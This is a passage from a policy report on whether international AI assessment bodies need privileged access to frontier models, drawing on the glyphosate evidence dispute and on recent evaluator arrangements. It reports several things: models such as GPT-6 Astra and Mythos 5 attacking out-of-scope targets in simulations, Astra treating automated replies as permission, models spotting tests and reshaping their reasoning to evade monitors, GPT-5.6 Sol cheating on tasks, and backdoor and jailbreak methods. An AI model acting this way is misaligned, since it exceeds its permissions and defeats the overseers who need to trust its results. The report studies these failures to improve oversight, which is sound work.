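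The IPCC has some experience relying on data from interested parties. Countries count and report their own greenhouse gas emissions, and a government may prefer a low figure. An IPCC task force writes detailed guidelines for compiling these national inventories, but the IPCC does not send inspectors to power stations. The AI bodies could try something similar, such as a standard way for developers to report how many attempts a test involved, which safeguards were on, and how much help the staff gave. This would need no access to any model, and it would have answered several questions that the July report left open about Mythos. Developers could still ignore the standard, and some governments might object that such guidelines exceed the UN Panel's mandate.

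### Glyphosate and the use of company studies

Other international bodies have had to decide what to do about unpublished company studies. The best-known example concerns glyphosate, the world's most widely used herbicide. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which is part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. In May 2016 the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), an expert group that the WHO convenes with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

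IARC reviews published studies, while the JMPR reviews both published and unpublished ones, according to a WHO statement quoted in Agri-Pulse's *Glyphosate unlikely to pose cancer risk through diet WHO says*. The JMPR, which read the companies' files, reached the more reassuring answer, but the difference in evidence may not be the reason. An advocate of access could say that IARC was missing evidence, and an opponent could say that the JMPR let industry influence it.

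But IARC and the JMPR were also answering different questions. IARC looks for hazards, meaning things that can cause cancer at some level of exposure. The JMPR was estimating a risk, the chance of harm from the amounts people eat. A chemical might cause tumours in someone who sprays it every week for thirty years but not harm someone who eats bread with traces of it. The WHO therefore called the two findings complementary. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) called them divergent in *WHO/FAO committee JMPR re-assesses glyphosate* (2016), though it too distinguished the JMPR's risk assessment from IARC's identification of a hazard.

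The JMPR's detailed findings further reduce its disagreement with IARC. It concluded that glyphosate does not cause cancer in rats but could not rule out that it does so in mice at very high doses. Someone could accept both findings and still think IARC had reason to worry about a hazard.

A fairer comparison is with the European Union's assessment, which also asked whether glyphosate is a hazard and used similar definitions of "limited" and "sufficient" evidence, but reached the opposite conclusion to IARC's. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017) compared the two assessments in detail in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*. They worked for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the BfR and had taken part in the EU assessment, so they were not neutral about who was right, but their account of which studies each side used is still informative.

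IARC and EFSA both relied mainly on company studies for the animal evidence, because only one published study had tested whether glyphosate itself causes cancer in rats, and it found no significant increase in tumours. EFSA read the original company reports, while IARC read summaries of them published by regulators, one from the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1993 and the other from the JMPR in 2004.

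By 2015 those summaries were more than a decade old. They covered two company studies in mice and four in rats, but the EU assessors had five more that they considered valid, two in mice and three in rats. So the evidence rule did affect what IARC knew, but this was because the summaries were out of date, not because IARC refused on principle to consider company evidence.

The evidence rule can't explain the whole disagreement, because IARC and EFSA had the same information from human studies. Some studies that compared people with and without non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, found a link with glyphosate. Cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time, did not confirm the link. IARC judged this to be limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people. Most of the EU's experts called it very limited and gave more weight to the cohort evidence.

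Even here the extra animal studies may have had some influence, because an ambiguous result in people looks more worrying if you already believe that the substance causes tumours in mice. Tarazona and colleagues thought that this interaction was probably important. Other scientists argued that the EU evaluation had serious flaws of its own. It seems likely that the missing studies account for some of the split between IARC and the EU, and a smaller part of the split between IARC and the JMPR, much of which arose because the two bodies asked different questions. I don't think anyone can say exactly how much without giving IARC's experts the additional studies and asking them to vote again.

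Reading company files doesn't reliably make assessors more lenient, either. Tarazona and colleagues compared the classifications of 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had assessed. They report that 29 classifications were equivalent, the EU was stricter on 14, and IARC was stricter on 11. These figures add up to 54, so there must be a small error somewhere. The comparison is also rough, because the two bodies often assessed a substance years apart. But if company data regularly misled the people who read it, one would expect the EU to be more lenient overall, and it wasn't.

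### What carries over to AI

The UN Panel and the Safety Report are in much the same position as IARC. They learn about unpublished tests when someone with access, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, publishes a summary. The glyphosate case suggests that this can work quite well if the summaries are recent and complete. A summary of a frontier model's abilities would be out of date in much less than ten years, so the AI bodies need their intermediaries to publish far more often than IARC's did.

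Copying the JMPR's rule without the system around it would be risky. Regulators in many countries require pesticide companies to carry out a set of safety studies, following standard methods, before they can sell a product. The EU assessors could therefore compare the studies a company sent with those it was required to send. Most countries have no comparable list of compulsory tests for AI developers. If the UN Panel agreed to accept unpublished results, a company could run ten tests and submit only the three that made its model look safest, which might leave the Panel worse informed despite the extra evidence. At a minimum, the Panel would need a list of every relevant test the company had run.

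Pesticide research also has an access problem. Farmers spray glyphosate in products that contain other ingredients, some of which may be more toxic to animals, and the manufacturers do not disclose the full recipe. As a result, Tarazona and colleagues wrote, independent researchers who find a harmful effect cannot say which ingredient caused it. Similarly, someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account cannot tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or a separate filter blocked it, and a filter may be much easier to remove. More studies of the product would not settle this, even if they were published in good journals.

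### Industry influence on published papers

Publication makes evidence easier to check, but a company can influence a journal article as well as a confidential file. This weakens the argument for relying on published literature, which depends on publication making evidence more independent. An industry-sponsored review in a scientific journal made the raw data from several of the glyphosate studies public. The review was useful to outsiders, but it also brought a company-funded interpretation into the peer-reviewed literature.

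A more troubling example emerged from lawsuits against Monsanto, which developed glyphosate as a herbicide. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review that found glyphosate safe, and later authors cited it widely. Internal company emails suggested that Monsanto employees had helped write the review without being listed as authors. The journal retracted it in 2025. For 25 years, anyone following a rule that favoured peer-reviewed work could have given the review more weight than an unpublished study whose origin was clear.

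AI research has a similar problem. Bommasani acknowledged that NeurIPS is entangled with the AI industry, which supplies many of its attendees and much of its funding and has an obvious interest in AI policy. He thought the conference could manage this with rules on conflicts of interest, as it does when reviewing papers. Such rules may be enough when a reviewer works for the company whose paper he is judging, but they don't help when only the company has the model or user records behind a paper, because then even an honest reviewer has nothing to check the results against.

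## What could testing a model show that reading about it cannot?

Scientists who can run a model can check a company's results against their own. How much they can check depends on what the company lets them do with the model.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which the UN Panel cites, makes a detailed case for deeper access. The paper is about auditors, and neither international body audits anyone. But most of its argument concerns what a tester can learn from each kind of access, which matters just as much to a scientific adviser.

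### Why a model's answers are not enough

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts a model might receive. One bad answer proves that the model can fail in that way, but even a thousand good answers can't rule the failure out, because it may depend on a prompt nobody thought of. The clearest case is a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as an odd phrase that makes a model behave differently. Testers who don't know the phrase will almost certainly never type it.

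Casper and colleagues added that results depend heavily on how testers word their prompts. A developer that knows the questions in advance can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give for their answers often differ from the process that produced them.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. Testers who have the weights can compute a gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would move the model towards a bad answer or away from it. Following the gradient instead of guessing, they can find strings of apparent gibberish that break a model's safeguards and that no person would think to type. However, researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying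 them on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues regarded such methods as an indirect version of white-box testing, which is fair, but the methods also let testers find some of a closed model's failures without its weights.

Their example of what internal activity can show is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. She could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals for weeks and conclude only that she had found no difference. If a classifier trained on the model's internal activity could not tell the conservatives from the liberals, she would have stronger evidence that the model does not pander to either. But a capable model will probably encode the user's politics if the user has mentioned them, and this is harmless if the answer stays the same. So the method could occasionally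 reassure her, but it would often add little to what she already knew.

Company documents can be as useful as access to the model. Records of the training data show whether it included the test questions. If it did, a high score may only reflect memorization. Outsiders can also use internal test results to see which problems the company has looked for, and then look for others.

Casper and colleagues called access "necessary but not sufficient" for a good audit and acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to analyse the internals of large models thoroughly.

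*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the more modest position that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and that anything deeper needs its own justification. Black-box tests work on any model, whatever its inner workings, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also describes their results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That was reasonable in October 2024, but the guarantee fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, as newer models may.

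### Which access answers which question?

Casper and colleagues' list of techniques has no entry for reading a model's reasoning traces, which few models produced in early 2024. Outside evaluators now use these traces routinely, often with the model's safeguards off. With those additions, the main kinds of access compare roughly as follows:

| What testers get | A question it can settle | What it leaves open |
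|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | Does the public product make this mistake today? | Whether the model or a separate filter is responsible |
| The model with safeguards off | Can the model do this dangerous task at all? | Whether the released product would allow it |
| Reasoning traces | Did the model write that an action was forbidden before taking it? | Whether the written reasoning led to the action |
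| Fine-tuning | How much training brings back an ability that the model refuses to use? | Whether anyone would go to the trouble |
| Weights and internal activity | Does the model encode a difference between tests and real use? | Whether the difference affects what it does |
| Company test records | How many tests did the company run but not publish? | Whether the tests were any good |
| Session logs | What did the agents do during an incident? | How often it would happen again |
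| Usage data | What do people use the model for? | Whether they are better off for it |

Testing a model with its safeguards off is most useful for showing that it has an ability, because one success is enough. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

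A failure is harder to interpret than a success. AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers allow them more computing power, so a model that fails under one limit may succeed under a higher one. The successes also had caveats, because the network had no human defenders and a misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

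In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 runs in all, and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines the worst case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to tamper with software that others rely on. The incident showed that a model could do this without anyone asking it to, but not how often it would, or whether other companies' models would do the same.

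*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested for such attacks safely. An AI model wrote 100 scenarios in which the tested model had to solve a hard cybersecurity challenge after earlier attempts had failed. The instructions listed the parts of the network it was allowed to attack. The tested model also appeared to have internet access that had been left on by mistake, but other AI models were inventing everything it saw, so an attack could not reach anyone. The researchers ran each scenario five times. AI models graded the transcripts, and people checked that the grading matched their own judgement.

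GPT-6 Astra tried to insert harmful code into an outsider's software, the most severe stage, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. (The decimals come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), since AISI's paper rounds them.) Some runs reached their limit while the model was still at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

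In the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. The phrase "despite being told not to" in the Help Net Security headline fits those four runs well, but a hurried reader could easily apply it to the 29.2%.

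To measure these rates, AISI needed a version of the model without the cyber classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. With the classifiers on, the test would largely have measured how well they worked. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often the released product would attack anyone.

To investigate why Astra attacked, AISI also needed its full reasoning traces. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs and always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In other runs it attacked a target that it had classified as out of scope. An attack by a model that misreads its instructions looks much the same from outside as an attack by one that understands them and goes ahead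 anyway, but clearer instructions would mainly help in the first case.

AISI tested Astra before its public release. OpenAI's system card of 3 September included results from an early version of the test, and AISI published its own account, with a more realistic simulation, on 28 September. The UN Panel's brief on losing control of AI agents came out a week before AISI's account. Access to AISI's results might have improved the brief, but the Panel would have seen them only days or weeks before the public did.

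In November AISI published the follow-up on Mythos 5, again using 100 simulated scenarios, full reasoning traces and no cyber classifiers. An outside evaluator can run similar tests on rival companies' models under similar conditions, which no developer can easily do alone. Such comparisons are perhaps the most useful thing testing offers a body whose job is to compare evidence.

### Models that recognise tests

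Souly and colleagues thought the main weakness of their results was that Astra may have noticed the simulation. It often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and it correctly pointed out some of the simulation's mistakes. It also reported mistakes that weren't there. For example, it dismissed a 64-character code as artificial because it had miscounted the characters as 63.

Astra may have behaved worse when it thought it was in a simulation, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it detects a test and make the results too reassuring. Astra sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that the target was simulated, so it might attack less often in real use. But it also attacked targets that it had earlier described as likely to be real, and AISI could not say how much of the increase in attacks from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was due to simulation awareness.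 Someone who sees only the outputs therefore can't be sure whether the tests overstate or understate the risk, or by how much.

More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026 AISI described placing an AI agent in a sandbox and trying to conceal the agent's location from it. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in July that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that favour their own continued operation.

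Testers can partly check whether a model recognises a test by reading its reasoning traces. They can count how often it mentions being tested, then compare its behaviour in runs with and without such mentions. If the traces contain none, testers with white-box access could look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. But to train a classifier for this, they would need examples in which they already knew whether the model judged the situation to be a test, which is very hard to establish if that judgement changes within a single run.

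The reasoning traces are also becoming less reliable. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI gave Astra more than 13,000 tasks to test whether it could control its written reasoning. When the reasoning was of moderate length, Astra altered it as instructed 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning.

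OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning "under adversarial conditions". Most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade the monitoring, and the company saw no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside ordinary text. So a trace in which a model plans an attack is still strong evidence of a problem, but a trace with nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that there is no problem. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

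After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need "deep access to internal systems" to tell whether a model had improved or was just hiding its misbehavior better, and an ordinary pre-release test does not provide that access. The kind of access METR had would therefore be of little help to a UN Panel member trying to settle this question, and a customer account would help even less.

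### METR's three scores for one model

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much a result can depend on a decision about scoring. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimated its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. In some tasks, for instance, it found hidden information about the correct answer instead of solving the problem. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours.

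The 71-hour estimate has an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). The interval is so wide because discarding the runs in which the model cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and none is obviously the right one. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do within the rules, while counting it as success gives the model credit for finding answers that would not exist in a real project.

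For this work, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The terms let OpenAI review METR's post. METR doesn't say how much of the cheating it could have caught without the reasoning. It published all three estimates, so a careful reader can see how uncertain they are, but the reader can't go through the runs and judge whether METR counted the right behavior as cheating.

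METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Even an outside evaluator with privileged access had to rely partly on evidence reported by the developer when its own test broke down. AISI has had a similar problem, reporting in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

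### What it costs to check a claim

Suppose a company says its model attacks out-of-scope targets in fewer than 1% of runs, and an assessment body wants someone to check. The calculations below are this report's own, using textbook formulas, and do not come from AISI or METR.

If testers run the model 300 times and see no attacks, they can put an upper limit of about 1% on the attack rate with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no attacks in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. More generally, the limit after *n* runs without an attack is about 3/*n*. That may not be reassuring enough for a company whose agents carry out a million similar tasks a week, since a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 attacks a week.

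Comparing two models takes a different calculation. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates and *p̄* is their average, the number of runs needed for each model is approximately:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

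Testers would need about 43 runs per model to distinguish a rate of 6.3% from one of 29.2%, but about 2,300 to distinguish 1% from 2%. The second difference is much smaller, and the formula for the number of runs divides by the square of the difference.

The AISI figures on its simulated company network give a rough idea of the price, though that was a different and probably longer test. Help Net Security reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that price, running two models 43 times each would cost about $14,000, running one model 300 times would cost $50,000, and telling 1% from 2% would cost more than $770,000. These totals exclude the cost of staff to design the scenarios and read the transcripts. An assessment body could therefore afford to have someone check for large differences between models, but it would struggle to verify small ones.

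The formulas also assume that the runs are independent. AISI ran each scenario five times, and a model that attacks once in a given scenario is probably more likely to attack in it again. In the extreme case where all five runs of a scenario always had the same result, 300 runs would give only as much information as 60 independent ones, and the upper limit would be near 5%, not 1%.

Repeating a test can't fix a badly chosen scenario. AISI could have run the test with its original instructions another thousand times without learning how much one added sentence would change the results.

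### Questions that model tests cannot answer

Many of the questions that governments put to these bodies, such as those on jobs, schools, elections and children, are not really about models.

Testers can measure how well a model writes software, but whether firms then hire fewer programmers depends on their customers, their costs and what their remaining staff do with the time they save. A model that answers every question in a school exam might help pupils learn or might do their homework for them, and researchers need to study pupils to find out which. Researchers studying an election could test how often a chatbot gives false information about candidates, but they would also need to find out how many voters ask such questions, whether they believe the answers, and what they would have read otherwise.

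AISI has better access to frontier models than almost anyone outside the companies, yet it uses other methods for questions like these. It ran a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks, examined what people were doing with 177,000 tools that AI agents use, and studied how voters use chatbots to look for political information. It could have done little of this work by testing models alone.

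Answering some social questions requires both models and people. AISI's research on persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, used large-scale experiments to measure how persuasive conversational AI can be. Privileged access may help researchers who want to vary the model as well as the conversation in such experiments. However, people may be harder to persuade outside a controlled experiment, when they are busy, distracted or talking to friends who disagree.

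Model tests alone cannot show how often chatbots harm people's mental health. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that sycophantic chatbots have been linked to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Testing can help explain when a chatbot panders to its users, and AISI has found that how users phrase their messages affects this. But to estimate how many vulnerable people receive such replies, and how many come to harm, the Panel would need usage data from the companies and health data from hospitals, which access to the model would not provide.

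## Who gets special access now, and would developers extend it to an international body?

A small group of outside organisations can already test frontier models in ways that customers cannot. Most have this access only because a developer agreed to it, and the developer usually has some say over what they see and publish. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have given outsiders more access than before. Both companies would probably give an international assessment body briefings and unpublished test results, and perhaps a version of a model to query. Judging by the terms they have offered so far, they are much less likely to give it weights, logs or unreleased models, and the US government could stop them if they tried.

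### Government testers

No British law requires companies to submit models to AISI, so the institute depends on agreements with developers. These agreements can give it considerable access, as its test of GPT-6 Astra showed.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release.

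In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (snapshots saved during training) and the final candidates for launch. It said it had worked with government institutes and private evaluators such as METR, and that it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The public might therefore first learn of an outside test from the developer's summary.

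Government institutes from several countries also belong to an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and runs joint tests. The first joint test used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta had already released, so the institutes could compare their methods without asking a developer to give all of them special access. An assessment body could learn from how they divided the work, but the exercise is poor evidence that a company would give a dozen governments access to a closed model.

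The European Commission is the exception because it can compel access. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the developer's compliance with the Act when the documents it has requested are not enough. It can ask for access through a programming interface or for deeper technical access, including to the source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

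The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can alert the Commission to a systemic risk, which can prompt an evaluation, and the Commission can appoint panel members to carry it out. This is probably the closest precedent for giving scientific advisers a legal route to a frontier model. But the advisers get access because the EU controls a market developers want to sell to, and the UN controls no such market. An evaluation under the Act also informs a regulator that can act on the result, and neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report has that power.

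### What private evaluators had before September

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much control over publication private evaluators used to concede to developers. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Both sides informally understood that this review would only check for confidential material, and METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

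Earlier in the year, METR had persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which compete with one another, to take part in the same exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies use in their own work might act against them. It stated that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

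This is encouraging for anyone who wants comparable evidence across companies. But METR had spent years building relationships with developers, and it asked for nothing that would bind them afterwards. An assessment body would have to build its own relationships from the beginning, or ask METR to do the work.

### The September pledges and what followed

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In it, he committed Anthropic to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators who would work inside the company (passage quoted in full in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to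 the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes a clause that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Under that clause, a company can choose its own evaluator. The accord is also weaker than Amodei's pledge of continuous access, because a yearly checklist audit would arguably satisfy the accord but not the pledge.

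Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to give the outside evaluator METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

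METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Middle-tier evaluators receive less information than METR but have similar rights to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI took longer, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers, will place six people in the company for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will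 study the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The table compares four of these arrangements. The terms for Apollo come partly from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Evaluator and company | What it can examine | What stays closed | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol before release, with and without safeguards | Most internal systems | OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information |
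| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anything outside that review | Anthropic must approve publication |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk staff can | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | METR, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, code and monitoring records | Models, periods and claims outside the agreed scope | Apollo, though OpenAI can remove confidential evidence |

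Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo's terms support this argument. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, whereas an ordinary employee could ask whoever was in charge of a training run why it had gone wrong. Apollo cannot publish what the authorised employees say unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so.

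OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva reported that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI denied this. Whoever is right, employees who saw this happen may be more careful about what they tell visitors, and a visiting UN scientist would presumably learn less from them than a METR evaluator they already know.

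Gyges made the more basic objection that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there, which is correct. METR has some protection, because expelling it after such a public commitment would embarrass Anthropic. But that doesn't help much if the company becomes slow to answer questions or narrows the scope of the next assessment.

### How much can an evaluator with good access publish?

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. They came from a separate project that began before the September pledge, but they are the best test so far of what happens when an evaluator learns a great deal that the company wants to keep secret. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

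In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers wrote that they could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They could tell readers about the redactions, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was worried about. This argument is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to protect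 its lead would make it too. Outsiders can't tell how much of the material was redacted to limit those risks and how much to protect Anthropic's lead.

The second report shows that the terms did allow an unwelcome finding. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low. But METR thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, and it concluded that the public version of the risk report understated how much the company's research was accelerating.

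An assessment body could cite both reports, but it couldn't examine the evidence behind METR's judgment. If its own members had done the work on the same terms, they would know more, but governments reading the assessment still couldn't examine the evidence, just as METR's readers can't now.

### Why would a developer say yes?

Developers gain credibility from outside testing. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside tests help to validate its safety claims, protect against blind spots and build trust. A year later, it also faced legal pressure. California sued OpenAI in the week that it announced its four assessors, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presented the assessments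 partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord.

An international body could offer a kind of credibility that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, cannot. A health ministry in Kenya or Indonesia deciding whether to rely on an American model may not have heard of METR, and would probably take more notice of a panel that includes scientists from its own region. Companies that hope to sell to governments around the world have some reason to value that credibility.

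Companies may also hope to influence the rules. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that, by Anthropic's own account, nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. A developer that works with an assessment body early could help decide what counts as a fair test. Business Standard reports that Amodei had called in June for mandatory testing and independent audits before release, with governments able to block models that fail. A company that expects compulsory testing loses less by accepting voluntary testing first, and gains if its rivals later have to follow.

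Developers' reasons to refuse are mostly about secrecy. Before Anthropic settled its terms with METR, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. For instance, if a new training method makes a model more capable but also more likely to cheat, an evaluator can't properly explain the cheating without describing the method.

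Cost is a smaller obstacle for the developer, although someone has to pay the evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies have given it free access and tokens (units of model use). Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, a consulting firm it has also engaged as an evaluator. A company could probably give the UN Panel free use of a model without much trouble, but sparing the engineers who can explain the results would be harder.

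Liability may matter more than cost. Evidence an assessor collects to understand an incident could also help someone sue over it. A company can limit this risk by agreeing on the scope in advance and withholding legally privileged material, as Anthropic has done with METR. But a UN report goes to every government, including those that are investigating the company or would like to, so the company's lawyers would probably advise against letting UN assessors investigate without such limits.

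Developers would find the assessment bodies less attractive than METR or Apollo for two reasons. First, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, whereas the General Assembly appoints the members of the UN Panel and governments nominate the Safety Report's advisers. Second, what the companies most need domestically is an auditor or evaluator, as the White House accord calls for, and neither body does that work. A developer could tell the Panel, with some justification, that it already gives METR access and that the Panel can read what METR publishes.

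According to the United Nations transcript, a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation journalist asked the Panel's co-chairs in July whether they sensed that technology companies and governments were willing to work with a panel like theirs, or even listen to it. Neither named a company that was willing. Maria Ressa replied that the Panel could supply the facts and that, if governments did not act, it would be up to their citizens to press them. None of the organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI have since named as evaluators is an international assessment body.

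The companies have cooperated in less demanding ways, such as reviewing drafts of the Safety Report. Most would probably answer a written list of questions, and at least Anthropic would probably let an assessment body's experts talk to the evaluators it already hosts. Each further step would be riskier for the company and give it little that it does not already get from METR.

### Governments as a second gate

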